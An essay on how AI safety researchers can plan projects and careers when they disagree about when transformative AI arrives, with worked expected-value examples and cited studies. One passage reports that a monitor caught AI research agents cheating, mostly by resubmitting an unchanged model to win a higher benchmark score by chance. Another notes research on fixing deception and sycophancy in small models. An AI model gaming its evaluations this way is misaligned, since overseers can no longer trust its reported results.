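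Dividing the project makes it 72% more valuable to the 2028 forecaster but only 3% more valuable to the 2055 forecaster. Preparing the early releases takes time, which might make the last part, the general account, less good. The 2055 forecaster should agree to the division only if this lowers the last part's value by less than about 3 of its 50 points. The 2028 forecaster should agree even if the last part loses all 50, because the first two parts alone are worth 27 points to her, more than the undivided project.

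The table also assumes that the tool stays useful however late AI arrives, which is doubtful for something built around current models. If the tool helps only when AI arrives within ten years, its expected value to him falls from 24.9 points to 4.6, and the whole divided project falls to 75, below the 92.9 he would get by publishing everything at the end. She loses only about 2 points. He could still divide the project, but he should ask for a first part that will last, such as a public collection of test cases that researchers can try on new kinds of model.

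Working in parts also lets the researcher reconsider at each stage. At the start, the 2028 forecaster gives the general account only a 22% chance of being ready in time, which might put her off starting. But if AI hasn't arrived after one year, she gives the second part a 51% chance, and if it hasn't arrived after three, she gives the last part a 61% chance. These figures assume that she learns nothing else about AI progress in the meantime. If new evidence makes her expect AI much sooner, she can switch to other work without losing what she has already released.

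Finally, dividing the project brings the two forecasters close to agreement about whether it is worth doing. The undivided project, like the book compared earlier with five one-year projects in a row, would have to be worth more than 9.4 one-year projects to the 2028 forecaster and more than 5.2 to the 2055 forecaster. If it is divided into three parts, it has to be worth more than 5.5 to her and 5.1 to him.

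## Deciding what to start now and what to leave until AI can help

The three-part plan assumes a year of work will be no more productive in 2030 than in 2027. That is probably wrong for some tasks, because AI keeps getting faster at them, and someone who puts such a task off may finish it before someone who starts today. The arrival date determines how much time a project has, and within that time, when to start each part depends on how quickly AI takes over research.

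### When a later start finishes sooner

Some safety researchers recommend putting off projects that consist mostly of coding, for the same reason it can make sense to delay a space launch. A probe that left for Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, in 2025 would probably arrive after one that left in 2040, because engines would improve in the meantime. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests that someone with a project that would take six months to a year should write a detailed proposal, then work on other things until AI agents can carry it out.

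Suppose a task would take *D* years at today's speed, and the speed at which a person can do it with AI's help doubles every *k* years. Someone who waits *w* years, and then works at the speed available on that day, finishes after

*w* + *D* / 2<sup>*w*/*k*</sup>

years. Waiting longer increases the first term and shrinks the second. The total is smallest when one more day of waiting saves exactly one day of work, which happens at

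*w* = *k* × log<sub>2</sub>(*D* × ln 2 / *k*).

This is positive only if *D* is more than about 1.44*k* (*k* divided by ln 2), so it is best to start any shorter task now. Someone who waits for the best moment always has 1.44*k* years of work left, however long the task would have taken if started now. The table shows the result for a five-year project, using the lognormal forecasts from earlier.

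| Speed doubles every | Best wait | Finished after | Chance AI arrives later, 2028 forecaster | Chance AI arrives later, 2055 forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 48% | 99% |
| 1 year | 1.8 years | 3.2 years | 34% | 97% |
| 2 years | 1.6 years | 4.5 years | 25% | 94% |
| 3 years | 0.6 years | 4.95 years | 22% | 93% |
| Never | None | 5 years | 22% | 93% |

The rule doesn't depend on the arrival date, because the schedule that finishes soonest also has the best chance of finishing in time under any forecast. The adviser and the student should therefore choose the same schedule if they agree about *k*, though she has more to gain from it. With a yearly doubling, waiting raises her chance from 22% to 34%, as much as she would gain by starting at once if her median date were about 13 months later. With a doubling every three years, waiting saves less than three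 weeks and isn't worth the trouble.

The rule rarely favours delaying short projects. A one-year project is worth putting off only if speed doubles in less than about eight months.

### Reasons to start sooner than the rule suggests

A researcher can switch to a better model halfway through a project, whereas a probe can't change engines on the way. If she could use every improvement on the day it appeared, she would always finish soonest by starting immediately. With a yearly doubling, the five-year task would take her 2.2 years, and the 2028 forecaster would give it a 47% chance of finishing in time. Waiting a year would delay the finish by only three and a half months and save her eight and a half months of work. So when a project can adopt new tools partway through, the reason to wait is to free time for something else.

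*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* describes a researcher who could either spend seven months on a big project now, or spend six months on ten small projects and then complete the big one in two months with better AI. If she waited, she would finish the big project a month later but would also have the ten small ones. The example assumes that AI makes the work 3.5 times as fast within six months, which is very optimistic.

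The rule also depends on a forecast of how much AI will speed up the work, which may be wrong. The 2028 forecaster has a 22% chance of finishing in time if she starts now. If she waits 1.8 years, her chance rises to 34% if the speed-up comes, but falls to 15% if it doesn't, because she then finishes after 6.8 years. She should therefore wait only if she thinks the speed-up is more than about 36% likely. She can reduce the risk by checking after six months whether AI has become noticeably faster at the task.

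Her gain is probably smaller than the table shows, because rapid progress in research tools is also a sign that transformative AI is close. If the median wait under a yearly doubling were 18 months instead of two years, waiting would raise her chance from 16% to 26%.

### Starting with the work AI can't speed up

Suppose half of a five-year project is coding that gets twice as fast every year, and AI doesn't speed up the other half at all. A researcher who does the coding first finishes after five years. If she leaves the coding until last, it takes her just over five months, and she finishes the project after 2.9 years. On the 2028 forecast, this order raises her chance of finishing in time from 22% to 37%, and she never has to sit idle. It works only if the other half doesn't depend on the results of the coding, which may rule it out for serial work.

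The slow half might include winning officials' trust, training a new colleague or following the same group of AI users for several years. It also includes some of the thinking, such as forming hypotheses and planning. The AI researchers Epoch AI interviewed about automating their work all expected engineering to account for most of the automation over the following five years. Forming hypotheses and planning seemed to take up relatively little of a project. Putting off planning would therefore save little time, and an AI agent will need a plan to work from.

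Some areas of safety research are easier to hand over to AI than others. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates them on seven factors, including how long their tasks are and how much insight they need. It reports Hobbhahn's view that evaluations and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) will be easier for AI than threat modelling (working out how AI could cause a disaster).

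David Africa, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, tentatively estimates that AI will automate well-defined mathematical and theoretical work only about 6 to 12 months after experimental machine learning. His estimate covers carrying out the work once someone has defined the problem. If the estimate is right, the student can't count on spending five years proving theorems by hand, but he may still be needed to decide which theorems would matter.

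### What AI agents could do in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested AI on questions whose answers it couldn't look up (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

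They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines on their own. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' research judgement was much worse. They started with hypotheses like those in the original papers but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the project, and both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way on one of the questions, although it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

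The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Still, the scores were so low that a slightly more lenient reviewer would not have changed the verdict.

AI agents may already be able to provide much of the engineering help that researchers are waiting for. A researcher with a precise experimental design can try giving it to an agent now. She has less reason to postpone choosing the question or deciding what would count as an answer, because the agents did these parts badly.

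Agents do much better when they can measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in small language models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and received a score from public benchmarks. For all ten failures, the agents' best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

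The study compared the agents with 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours each to devise a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that these people worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had only one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of about 150. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, and the study paid its human researchers $150. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

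Starting a five-year project to invent training fixes by hand therefore looks like a poor choice on either forecast if people can already measure the failures. Building benchmarks is a better choice, because some new or rare failures have none, and an agent can't tell whether its fixes work without one. Chen and colleagues also warn that failures which appear only after days of work will need much longer experiments, so agents may not fix them nearly as fast.

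### Faster work still needs checking

The waiting rule assumes that someone who starts late gets the full speed-up from AI on the first day. At one software company, developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, and doubled only after about nine months of use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within twelve months. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

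After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues' main estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46 times. They are more confident in its direction than its size, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. If research sped up by that much every year, the doubling time would be about 1.8 years, and the 2028 forecaster's chance of finishing the five-year project would be 26% instead of 34%. Even a yearly gain of 1.46 times may be too high an assumption, since the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and the number of pull requests is a poor measure of their usefulness. The 3.5-fold gain in six months in the example of the ten small projects would be far faster than anything seen at the company.

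If skill with AI tools comes from using them, someone who only waits will start slowly. She would do better to spend the time on small AI-assisted projects and on setting up the systems she will need later. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* also argues for preparing early, and cites a rough estimate by Greenblatt, who imagines one year with AI that makes work 3 times as fast and another with AI that makes it 10 times as fast. He thinks safety researchers might lose half the benefit to delays and other difficulties, leaving them with about six extra years' worth of work.

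Review may limit the speed-up further. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person left a written comment on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, but that measure would miss problems that take longer to show up.

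Careless checking is more dangerous in safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that an AI system is safe when it isn't, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Many of the tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so people and AI agents could overlook the same errors.

If one year of the five-year project is final checking that AI can't speed up, the best schedule with a yearly doubling takes 3.9 years instead of 3.2. The 2028 forecaster's chance of finishing in time then falls from 34% to 29%. The waiting period is a good time to train reviewers and agree on standards of evidence, because the checking itself can't start until there are results.

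### Leaving unfinished theory for AI to continue

A researcher can also start work and leave AI to finish it. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that this makes theory, especially decision theory and theoretical work on agency, worth pursuing even if people alone would need decades to complete it. Once AI can do alignment research, people will have to tell it what to work on, and they can direct it better along lines of research they already partly understand. Without that understanding, they will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. Nesov's argument applies even if transformative AI is unlikely to arrive late.

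In the replies, David Manheim strongly agreed and added that superintelligence could still be a long way off when the first rough version of AGI appears. Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. He pointed out that theory takes time away from work on current models or policy, and that theorists have a motive to believe Nesov's argument.

Even a tenth of the value would make a difference to very long projects. The 2028 forecaster gives a twenty-year theoretical programme a 3% chance of finishing in time. If AI could save a tenth of the value of an unfinished programme, the programme would be worth 12% of its full value to her. It would then have to be about 6 times as valuable as a one-year project to be the better choice, instead of about 26 times. (A tenth is generous for work that has barely begun when AI arrives.)

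Someone must also be willing to run the AI. One reader of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argued that a company's agents will pursue a theory only if the company's leaders, or agents they trust, choose it, so theorists need to make their work credible to them. Another replied that outsiders could use publicly available models instead. Others doubted this because companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research or stop selling their best models to everyone. Kirgis and colleagues have already run into a small example of such restrictions. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited what Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research.

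People must also be able to trust the research that AI produces. Someone replied that the AI doing the research would itself be misaligned. The errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe are a problem even if the AI is aligned, and theoretical work is especially vulnerable to them because no benchmark can show that a definition of agency is the right one.

Charbel-Raphaël also feared that unfinished theory could commit AI to a mistaken approach. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues tended to follow the existing literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used essentially the same technique, which built on a 2023 paper. On two other failures, they changed technique when another scored better, but a theorist's agents would have no such scores to help them correct a mistaken approach.

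The value depends on three conditions: someone runs the AI, people can trust its results, and the direction is sound. If each had an independent 50% chance of being met, an eighth of the value would remain, which is close to Charbel-Raphaël's guess.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a head start from a person helps. They started 30 runs with an idea that a researcher had developed in a day and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This seems to count against Nesov, but every run could also draw on a survey of earlier research, which may have helped. When the team removed the survey in a single test on sycophancy, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement instead of 29%. These results are weak evidence about problems without benchmarks, which are the ones Nesov cares about.

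A theorist can make her work easier to continue by writing down what evidence would refute each hypothesis and which failures wouldn't, since the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave up reasonable hypotheses after weak tests. One reader of Nesov's post thought the most useful things to prepare were a way to verify the approach and evidence of whether it could work. Another compared this to ageing research, where AI may one day analyse the data but someone has to spend decades collecting it first. For AI safety, that could mean recording how today's models behave before companies withdraw them.

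Publishing definitions before theorems would help both AI systems and other researchers. The student could include tests that any proposed solution must pass, which he would need for his thesis anyway.

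## Testing advice that assumes a date you do not share

The student can prepare his thesis for AI to continue, but his adviser still wants him to drop it for something he can finish within the year. Advice based on 2028 can be useful to someone who expects transformative AI in 2055, as long as it keeps most of its value if AI arrives late and he has no much better option. The student shouldn't dismiss the advice just because he rejects the date, since he gives AI a 19% chance of arriving within ten years and most of her reasons may not depend on the date. But someone with decades to work usually has a good alternative, and the advice has to be better than that alternative.

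He can test the advice in five steps:

1. Find the timeline premise, which is the arrival date that the advice assumes, and check whether a different date would change the advice.
2. List what else the advice assumes, for example that today's methods and companies will still matter, or that takeoff will last only months.
3. Estimate what each thing it asks of him would be worth if AI arrived late.
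4. Look for harm that it could do to him or to others if AI arrived late.
5. Compare it with his best alternative, using his own forecast.

Advice often assumes a date for transformative AI without stating it. *What should you do next?*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, tells staff at the companies building the most capable AI models that their influence "may disappear soon". How soon depends partly on when transformative AI arrives. Funders also assume a date when they turn down slow projects. One advocate of human intelligence enhancement has heard several times from funders that AGI is coming too soon for such work to matter. If a funder thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving within 20 years, a 20-year project has a 10% chance of finishing first. At 40%, the project's chance rises to 60%, which makes it six times as valuable. The 2055 forecaster puts the chance of AGI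 within 20 years at 38%, so he should ask for a funder's figure before he accepts that a project is too slow.

Advice can also assume that what people do before transformative AI will matter afterwards only by changing how AI arrives. One writer thought this at least 50% likely to be roughly true, but not certain. People who campaigned for democracy or against slavery before the Industrial Revolution seem to have improved the world after it, and not only by changing how industry developed.

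### What the student gives up by following the advice

The table compares advice designed for early arrival with an alternative designed for late arrival. The payoffs are invented and already include leverage. Early arrival means within ten years, which the 2055 forecaster thinks is 19% likely and the 2028 forecaster thinks is 91% likely.

| Plan | Worth if AI arrives early | Worth if AI arrives late | Expected value, 2055 forecaster | Expected value, 2028 forecaster |
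|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice built for early arrival | 10 | 4 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| Same advice, with longer-lasting results | 10 | 8 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Alternative built for late arrival | 1 | 12 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the student followed the advice in the first row, he would lose about 48% of the value he could expect from the alternative. If he could make the results last, so that they were worth 8 points if transformative AI arrived late, he would lose only about 15%. The advice becomes his better choice once it is worth more than about 9.9 points if AI arrives late, which is almost as much as it is worth if AI arrives early.

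The 2028 forecaster would make a bigger mistake by following advice built for 2055. She would lose 79% of her expected value by choosing the alternative. To match the first row, the alternative would have to be worth about 9.2 points, instead of 1, if transformative AI arrives early.

The payoffs also determine who should take the advice. It gains 9 points if AI comes early (10 − 1) and loses 8 if AI comes late (12 − 4), so it suits anyone who gives early arrival more than an 8 / (8 + 9) = 47% chance. With lognormal forecasts as broad as the two used here, that is anyone with a median before about the end of 2037. If the results last, the threshold drops to 31%, and the advice suits anyone with a median before the spring of 2045. If an adviser and a student are on the same side of the threshold, they can disagree by many years and still agree on the plan.

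Even people who share a forecast can have different best alternatives. Delaney thinks staff at frontier AI companies and in key government jobs should focus more on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones. A student who prepares for 2028 will probably achieve little by then, so she gives up more by neglecting her training.

### Planning for the date when you expect most influence

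In one online discussion, someone had decided to plan for transformative AI arriving after 2040, whatever the right forecast was. They didn't rule out an earlier arrival, but expected to have much more impact if it came after 2040 than if it came before 2030.

Such a plan can make sense even on an early forecast. The 2028 forecaster sees a 63% chance that transformative AI arrives before 2030 and a 6% chance that it arrives in 2040 or later, so she should plan for the later period only if she could do nearly 11 times as much good in it. The 2055 forecaster puts those chances at 3% and 75%, so he should plan for the later period unless he could do about 25 times as much good in the earlier one.

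*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* turns this reasoning into an exercise. A newcomer writes down what she would do if she were certain that AGI would arrive in 2027, in 2032 or in 2042. She estimates how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe, multiplies that by the probability she gives the plan's date, and pursues the plan with the highest result. At the end of 2026, she might use 2028, 2035 and 2055 instead.

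As described, the exercise counts each plan only at its own date, so it ignores transfer. In the example above, the student would score the early plan at 1.9 and the alternative at 9.7, even if the early plan were worth 8 points on late arrival. He would think that choosing the early plan gave up 80% of the value, when it actually gave up 15%. It is better to estimate every plan's value at every date, which takes nine estimates instead of three.

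The exercise comes with a warning against changing one's probabilities to justify a plan one already likes. People can also fool themselves about their influence. One reader had often heard aspiring researchers say they chose a doctorate because they would have no impact if AI came soon. He thought they were overlooking governance and outreach. Someone else, who had argued for years that AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2028, complained that people neglect early arrival because it is hard to think of plans for it. People who expect to have little influence if AI arrives early may therefore just not have looked very hard for useful things to do.

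### Does work for early arrival keep its value?

Greenblatt argues for focusing on early dates partly because he expects work aimed at early arrival, in most areas, to keep its value fairly well if AI comes late, and to do little harm. He thinks work aimed at late arrival tends to keep less of its value if AI comes early.

The payoffs in the table support Greenblatt's view of which plan transfers better, since the early plan keeps 40% of its value at the other date and the late plan keeps only 8%. The student still loses nearly half his expected value by following the early plan, because the late plan is so much better if AI comes late. So Greenblatt could be right about transfer without giving the student enough reason to change his plans. The advice does work for someone with Greenblatt's own forecast, even if the early plan keeps only 40% of its value. He gives full automation of AI R&D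 a 50% chance within five years, which is above the 47% threshold if transformative AI follows soon after.

One reader doubted that work for early arrival does little harm. In this reader's view, Anthropic and others argued that AI could come soon, so they should reach the frontier and try to make it safe, and then they pushed the frontier forward. Planning for an early date would then help bring it about, and someone who expects 2055 would have the most time to lose. Another reader answered that companies founded to build AGI will build it with or without a good excuse. The reply was that belief in early arrival can still affect whether people work for these companies, or fund them in the hope of reducing risk. The student should include such harm in the late payoff. If it lowered that payoff below about −2.3 points, he would do better to do nothing than to follow the advice.

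He should also count the training he would miss. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* describes newcomers who become convinced that AI is close and drop everything for projects that could pay off quickly, although many lack the skills to add much. They may do little good at either date. (One reader thought people exaggerate how long the training takes, since a few researchers have made useful contributions in their first year, mostly with a background in machine learning.)

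Exhaustion is another risk. Someone who works at a pace that ruins his health in three years may be glad he did if transformative AI arrives in 2028, but on the student's forecast he would probably still have decades of work to do. Ord says people working on AI safety are in a race and don't know whether it is a sprint or a marathon.

Credibility is also hard to recover. Ord fears that if nothing transformative has happened by 2035, the public may regard people who warned about AI as discredited. He therefore recommends being less willing to say things that would look foolish if transformative AI arrives late. If a student repeats his adviser's date to an official and the date proves too early, the official may not listen to him in 2040.

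There is very little evidence on how well work transfers. Greenblatt presents his view as an expectation and gives no cases. One useful case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment technique in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), it has helped people control models but has arguably also sped up the field. Both the benefits and the harm would still matter if transformative AI arrived late, and it is hard to say which is larger. Other cases from earlier in this decade suggest that some work transfers poorly. Plans drafted for a government takeover of AI companies remain unused, and Campos's advice to keep quiet about AGI no longer applies.

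Nobody seems to have followed a group of people who planned for an early date and measured how much of their work stayed useful. Delaney thinks it would be interesting even just to know how much of the field's effort goes towards each date. We could learn little about what will last until 2055 from a study of people who began planning for the 2020s a few years ago. The student's estimate of the late payoff will therefore be mostly his own judgement, and he should try several values, as in the table.

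### How easily he could change plans later

If the student can switch plans, a wrong date does him less harm. Delaney argued that people can usually move from early plans to late ones more easily than from late plans to early ones. How much this matters depends on the forecast. If each started with a late plan and reconsidered after three years, the 2028 forecaster would put the chance that AI had already arrived at 63%, and the student would put it at 3%. The student can therefore start with a late plan and very probably still have time to reconsider. He would also need enough warning to do something useful before AI arrived.

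Or he could follow his adviser for three years and then switch to the alternative. Suppose this kept only 6 of the 10 points on early arrival, because he expects most early arrivals to come after he has switched. This plan would beat starting the alternative at once only if the delay left him at least 10.8 of the alternative's 12 points. That may be realistic for a project he can resume where he left off.

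The delay would do more harm in community building, which Delaney treats as an exception. A reader of Lawsen's *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* (2023) estimated that if AI comes soon, the AI safety community will probably still be growing by 10–20% a year or more when it does. At 10–20% growth, recruiting three years later would be 25–42% less effective, which would cut the alternative from 12 points to between 7 and 9. The detour would then reduce the student's expected value by 15–31%.

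### Skipping or leaving a doctorate

Some students already make decisions based on early dates for transformative AI. Landymore's *AGI In the Sky* reports on a student who left MIT because she feared AGI would wipe out humanity before she could graduate. The 2028 forecaster gives transformative AI a 72% chance of arriving within four years, and the 2055 forecaster gives it 5%. The 2055 forecaster might share her fear of what AI would do, but he would have much less reason to leave university.

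Advice that assumes a date you don't share may also rest on reasons that don't depend on the date. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany, gives six reasons against doing one. Only one of them, that a PhD takes three to seven years, depends on when transformative AI arrives. The other five apply just as well to someone who expects it in 2055. Most papers have no effect outside academia, academics often don't know which problems matter most at AI companies, and they lack computing power and access to the best models. Feedback comes slowly, and doctoral students tend to be unhappy. The lack of effect outside academia is a weaker objection for a student doing foundational research, because nobody expects that work to be ready for a company to use.

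Alex Lawsen, writing as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, calculated how much a delay matters. In early 2023, a Metaculus forecast gave AGI a 41% chance of arriving after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance of having arrived already. If work after AGI is worthless, a career that starts six years late keeps 41/91, or 45%, of its value. A six-year doctorate would have been worthwhile if it made someone a little more than twice as effective.

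With the two forecasts used here, a five-year doctorate would have to make the 2028 forecaster about 4.5 times as effective afterwards to be worthwhile, but the 2055 forecaster only 1.08 times. Both figures are too high, because doctoral students also do useful research. Lawsen singles out a paper that Collin Burns produced in the second year of his doctorate.

Lawsen concludes that how well a doctorate suits the person matters much more than when transformative AI arrives. One reader replied that the fit should have to be better if AI is coming sooner. The reader is right when the gap is as large as 2028 to 2055, because the same doctorate has to help someone who expects AI in 2028 about four times as much as someone who expects it in 2055. Another reader thought that moving a median forecast from 25 years away to 20 would make little difference, but that the chance of AI arriving within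 ten years could matter a great deal.

The best argument for the student's doctorate is that it could train him to lead research. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan say in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that it typically takes around five years to learn to develop a research agenda. A good supervisor can judge in a meeting an idea that might take a student six months to test. They think this path looks poor if transformative AI will probably arrive within five years, but much better if it is ten years away, because about five years would remain for leading research. On average, the 2028 forecaster can expect only about 0.7 of those five years of leading research before AI arrives, while the 2055 forecaster can expect more than four.

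They don't recommend a doctorate for most jobs in AI safety. A company can train a research engineer faster, and a doctorate is of limited use for operations or communications. One reader objected that many doctorates teach bad methods and sometimes reward fraud. Gleave agreed that applicants should closely question a supervisor's current students before accepting a place. But he thought that even a doctorate with an imperfect supervisor teaches basic habits, such as repeating experiments and reporting uncertainty. He often finds these habits missing in AI safety research by people without that training.

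Doctorates are also an exception to the rule that plans assuming early AI are easier to leave than plans assuming late AI. Lawsen points out that dropping out of a doctorate is easier than dropping into one. Gleave and colleagues warn that someone who returns to academia from industry must also take a large pay cut. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* says that a student who comes to expect AI early can leave, although this may upset their supervisor and reflect badly on the safety community.

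So the adviser's date for transformative AI gives the student almost no reason to drop his doctorate, though a poor supervisor or a wish to work as an engineer might. He could decide in advance when to reconsider the doctorate, as the person who quit one in Germany did before starting.

### Joining a frontier company now

Advice of this kind usually assumes a timeline when it says "now". In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd said that extrapolating the growth in AI revenue for another three years seems to imply something like AGI in three or four years. Someone who believed this would have little time to train before joining a company. The 2055 forecaster, who like Erdil expects growth to slow, can accept the advice to join a company but question the urgency.

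Much of what he would gain there should last. 80,000 Hours recommends considering some jobs in safety research, governance and information security because they offer access to the strongest models and the people who build them. Employees also learn how the industry works and gain a valuable credential. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI. 80,000 Hours picked these successes to encourage others, so they show what is possible but not what usually happens.

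Influence over a company's decisions will last less well, since other companies may lead by 2055. The job could also do harm. 80,000 Hours thinks most jobs at these companies mainly speed up AI, leaving less time to make it safe. It allows for two exceptions: slowing down now might make a later takeoff faster, and an unusually careful company might reduce the danger from careless ones. It gives less weight to the argument that someone else would take the job anyway, because the person a company picks will probably do the work better than the next candidate.

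The student might also find it hard to leave. His colleagues could gradually persuade him to worry less about the risks, and the pay might keep him there after he decided to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. Governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in an AI company.

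By his forecast, if he finished the doctorate before applying, there would be a 93% chance that transformative AI hadn't yet arrived. If a company offered him a safety job that would train him better than his supervisor could, he would have a good reason to accept, regardless of when he expected transformative AI. He could then set a time to review the decision and live on a strict budget, as Gleave and colleagues suggest for people who may later take a pay cut to start a doctorate.

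### Working only on current language models

Advice to work only on current language models assumes that transformative AI will arrive soon and that it will be built much like those models, two assumptions that tend to go together. Lawsen thinks that if AGI arrives early, it is more likely to have come from something like today's best systems. Delaney suggests that a late arrival might follow a long slump and use a different kind of AI. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2055 can therefore agree that current models are the right ones to study if AI comes early, and still doubt that they should study nothing else.

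Suppose he thinks there is a 30% chance that AI arriving late will resemble today's language models. Work on current models is worth 10 points if the resemblance holds. If it doesn't, a fix that depends on the details of one kind of model might still be worth 1.5 points, mostly for what he learned by doing it. The late payoff is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1.5, or about 4, as in the first row of the table. A test or method that also works on other kinds of AI might be worth 7 points instead of 1.5, which raises the late payoff to about 8. So by choosing that kind of project within the adviser's field, he could reduce his loss from about 48% to about 16%.

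He wouldn't need a frontier company's computers for much of this. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says, in a reply to a reader, that academics can do good interpretability research on small models, build benchmarks, or look for weaknesses in existing systems. Their main difficulty is getting someone with more computing power to like an idea and try it at a larger scale.

He should reject the word "only". A few months with current models could show him whether the definitions in his thesis describe anything that real systems do, which would help him at either date. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* also suggests blending plans, because some projects for early arrival prepare people for later work better than others do. He should stop when another month with current models would teach him less than a month on the thesis.

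## When to state a timeline in advice, and how

The student had to work out which parts of his adviser's advice depended on 2028. She could have told him, but if she had only said that AI was coming in 2028, they might have spent the whole meeting arguing about forecasts. An adviser should mention a date if the recommendation would change for someone with a different but credible forecast. The most useful date to give is the one at which the recommendation changes, which may be far from when she expects transformative AI to arrive.

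### When a date helps

In the earlier example with invented payoffs, advice that assumed early arrival suited anyone whose median forecast was before about the end of 2037. Informed people have medians on both sides of that date, so a student can't tell whether the recommendation applies to him unless he also hears the timeline behind it. But some advice is good whatever the forecast, such as publishing his definitions and open problems before he has any theorems. If his adviser adds "because AI is coming in 2028", she gives him a reason to reject advice he would otherwise have taken.

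The listener also needs to know which event the year refers to. The dates for Metaculus's two questions on general AI are about four years apart, so two people who quote "the Metaculus date" could name different years without disagreeing. Sometimes the adviser can avoid the problem by giving the date of a decision instead. For example, a briefing for a parliamentary vote in 2027 has to be ready before the vote, whenever transformative AI arrives.

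An adviser may also give a date when her advice depends on a different assumption. If she says "AI is coming in 2028, so don't rely on governments", she may be assuming that takeoff will last only a few months, too short a time for governments to react. Someone who expects an equally fast takeoff in 2050 has the same reason not to rely on an emergency response, although governments would have more time to pass laws beforehand. If the adviser gives takeoff speed as her reason, she and the person she is advising can discuss that instead of the date.

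A commenter on Campos's comparison of governance strategies objected to the idea of "having" a 5–10 year timeline, because people may say that the figure is shorthand for a distribution but then discuss it as if it were a single year. The commenter suggested asking which strategies will have helped if AGI arrives in 2030. An adviser and a student can work on that question together without having to believe that AGI will arrive then. They can ask it again for 2040 and 2055, and each can weight the answers by their own probabilities.

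The same commenter worried about high-risk gambles, which tend to look good only to people who are too sure of the date. Suppose a gamble does 10 points of good if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2029 and 20 points of harm if it doesn't. Someone who is certain that AI will arrive in 2028 values the gamble at 10. The 2028 forecaster sees a 63% chance that AI will arrive by the end of 2029, so the gamble's expected value for her is about −1 and she should refuse it.

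### The case for advice that works on any date

The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI, thinks people in AI safety spend far too much time on timelines. On this view, a plan that changes with every new forecast probably depends too much on details. Discussing dates feels like a game with a right answer, and it can frighten newcomers without helping them decide what to do.

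The leader also describes people who give up projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turn out to be worse. The 2028 forecaster's probabilities support this complaint. If a three-year project delivers a third of its value at the end of each year, she can expect 53% of its value to arrive in time. Suppose she drops it, searches for six months and finds a project that delivers all its value after another 18 months. She gives the new project a 50% chance of finishing in time, so its full value must be at least slightly higher than the original's to justify the switch.

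One respondent agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but defended planning around a distribution, preferably one over when people will make the most important decisions about AI. The respondent also said that forecasts had drawn people to AI, including some in governments, who would otherwise have worked on other problems. The leader of PauseAI US answered that timelines create panic and invite listeners to quibble with the forecast. The respondent thought a specific forecast might instead help people who vaguely feel that disaster is inevitable, and added that published models sometimes give later dates than people hear at AI companies and Bay Area parties.

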